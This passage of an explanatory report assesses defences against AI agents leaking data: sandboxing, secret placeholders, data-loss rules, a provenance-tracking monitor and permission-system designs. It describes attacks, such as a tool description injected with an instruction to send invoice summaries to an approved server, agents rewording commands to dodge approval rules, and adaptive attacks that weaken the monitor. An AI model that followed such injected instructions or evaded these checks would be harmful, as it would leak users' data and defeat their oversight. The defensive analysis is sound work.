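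The 84% figure measures interruptions, not leaks. Anthropic did not report how many of the commands that no longer needed approval were harmful, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The tester study suggests that fewer prompts alone would not make people reliable. The stronger argument for a sandbox is that a command without network access cannot send anything out, even if the user would have approved it.

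Both network access and file access must be limited. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to regain network access.

Anthropic documents several gaps in Claude Code's current sandbox. It is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file and web tools run outside it, and so do MCP servers on the user's machine, including any that would send Anna's email. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Unless the user restricts them, sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords, so protection against leaks depends mostly on limits on network access.

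The list of permitted network addresses starts empty. In manual mode, the first connection to a new address triggers a prompt, and the user can allow the address for that session or permanently. Approving an address is a much broader decision than approving one transfer. A user who allows github.com in order to download a program also allows uploads to the site, which hosts strangers' projects as well as the user's own. By default, the sandbox checks the name of the site but not the content of encrypted traffic. Organisations can switch off these prompts and refuse every address not on a fixed list.

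Claude Code can also hide passwords and access tokens from sandboxed commands. The command receives a placeholder, and software outside the sandbox swaps in the real value only when a request goes to a site the user has approved for that secret. A leak to any other site would contain only the placeholder. The user has to list the secrets to protect. The method works only for secrets like these, so it can't protect a payroll file that the agent needs to read.

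A list of approved destinations does not prevent exfiltration when the attacker controls one of them. Microsoft gives the example of a finance team that approves an outside service for checking suppliers' bank details. The tool's description is then updated with an instruction for the agent to attach a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices to its request. The data goes to an approved server, and the analyst receives a normal answer. A data-loss rule could catch this because it checks a call's arguments for sensitive content regardless of destination.

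Microsoft sells such rules but published no error rates for them. They probably work best on data with a recognisable form, such as card numbers. A plain-language summary of unpaid bills is harder to recognise, and a rule that did recognise it might also stop the company from sending it to its accountant.

### Tracking where the data came from

The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses its record of where files came from to check each transfer against the user's restriction. If the user has said who may receive what, it can distinguish the accountant's summary from the attacker's. Hossain and colleagues tested it on 240 scripted checks, without human participants. It flagged 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the 120 legitimate actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" for two.

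In a separate test, the monitor decided whether two agents could carry out their actions.

| Agent's model | Harmful effects, monitor off | Monitor on | Legitimate tasks completed, monitor off | Monitor on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The monitor had small drawbacks, with each agent completing four fewer tasks and each check taking about 24 milliseconds. In the same paper's user study, volunteers approved 24% of unsafe requests even when the display stated the consequence. The two tests used different cases, so their results can't be compared exactly, but the monitor's task was harder because it had to work out the consequence itself.

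Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor. Without the record of which files came from which, it caught 60% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. When it wasn't told what the user had forbidden, it had to judge actions by whether they were sensitive in general. It then caught 37.5%, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120.

Attacks adapted to the monitor lowered its detection of those violations to 75%. When some events were missing from the record, detection fell to 64%, and agents finished only 77% of legitimate tasks because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't judge. Events could be missing in practice too, since an assistant may use tools from many makers, and a client can't easily see what each tool does with a file. Both agents ran on small models that were easy to mislead, so a stronger agent would probably propose fewer harmful actions,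 leaving the monitor less to prevent.

### Effort, formal rules and predictable enforcement

Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor a written policy, which real users seldom have. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions and examined how much work each requires of the user, whether its rules are written formally, and whether it enforces them predictably.

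Michael and Roesner found 12 systems that demand little effort from users, for example by accepting instructions in ordinary language or predicting what the user would want. Eleven systems state their rules formally, with a precise meaning that software can check. Twelve enforce rules predictably, either through ordinary program code or by asking the user. Five of the low-effort systems also enforce rules predictably, and two have formal rules, but they conclude that no system fully achieves all three aims. However, their own lists place FORGE under all three headings, so the gap may be narrower than they suggest.

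The aims conflict because people and programs need different kinds of rule. A program can enforce "Email only people in my contacts" every time, but that rule blocks the first message to a new client. "Don't share anything private" is easy to say and covers far more, but a person or a model has to interpret it for each call. Translating general rules into precise ones leaves gaps. In one system that Wang and colleagues cite, a language model wrote only about 71% of the rules needed.

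Michael and Roesner consider two systems closest to combining all three aims. One, PRUDENTIA, relies on frequent questions to the user. The other, AC4A, lets people state rules in ordinary language but leaves part of the enforcement to code from the tools' makers, and that code may itself use AI. Only six of the 21 designs in the survey clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The survey compares designs and did not test how many leaks any of them stops.

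### What remains for the person

The tests show fairly clearly which decisions to take away from the user. A program can keep a command off the network, withhold a password or refuse a recipient whom the user has ruled out, as reliably at the 200th call as at the first. Asking the user about such cases adds a chance of error, as when Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had flagged as doubtful. Anthropic's hard block on sending secrets out gives the user no "allow" button to press by mistake.

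A person is more useful when the missing fact is what the user wants. In Anthropic's March tests, most of the automated reviewer's misses involved the question of whether a vague request covered a particular action, which the user could have answered in a few seconds. Client software can detect that a contract is about to go to a new law firm, but not whether the user has hired the firm.

Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the monitor's "unknown" cases to the user with a statement of what evidence is missing. In their test, the monitor returned "unknown" for two of 120 legitimate actions. At that rate, 1,000 harmless actions would produce about 17 questions, few enough for someone to read each one. The estimate is rough because it relies on two cases, and the number of questions would rise quickly if the record had gaps. Nearly all the questions would still concern harmless actions, so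 the user would need the monitor's evidence to notice a harmful one.

Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact actions such as sharing data outside the company or changing accounts. Claude Code users can write a rule that forces a prompt for a chosen command, such as one that publishes code, but Anthropic warns that the agent can write the same command in a form the rule doesn't cover. A person who wants to approve or reject everything that leaves the computer therefore needs a check on the transfer itself, whichever command starts it.
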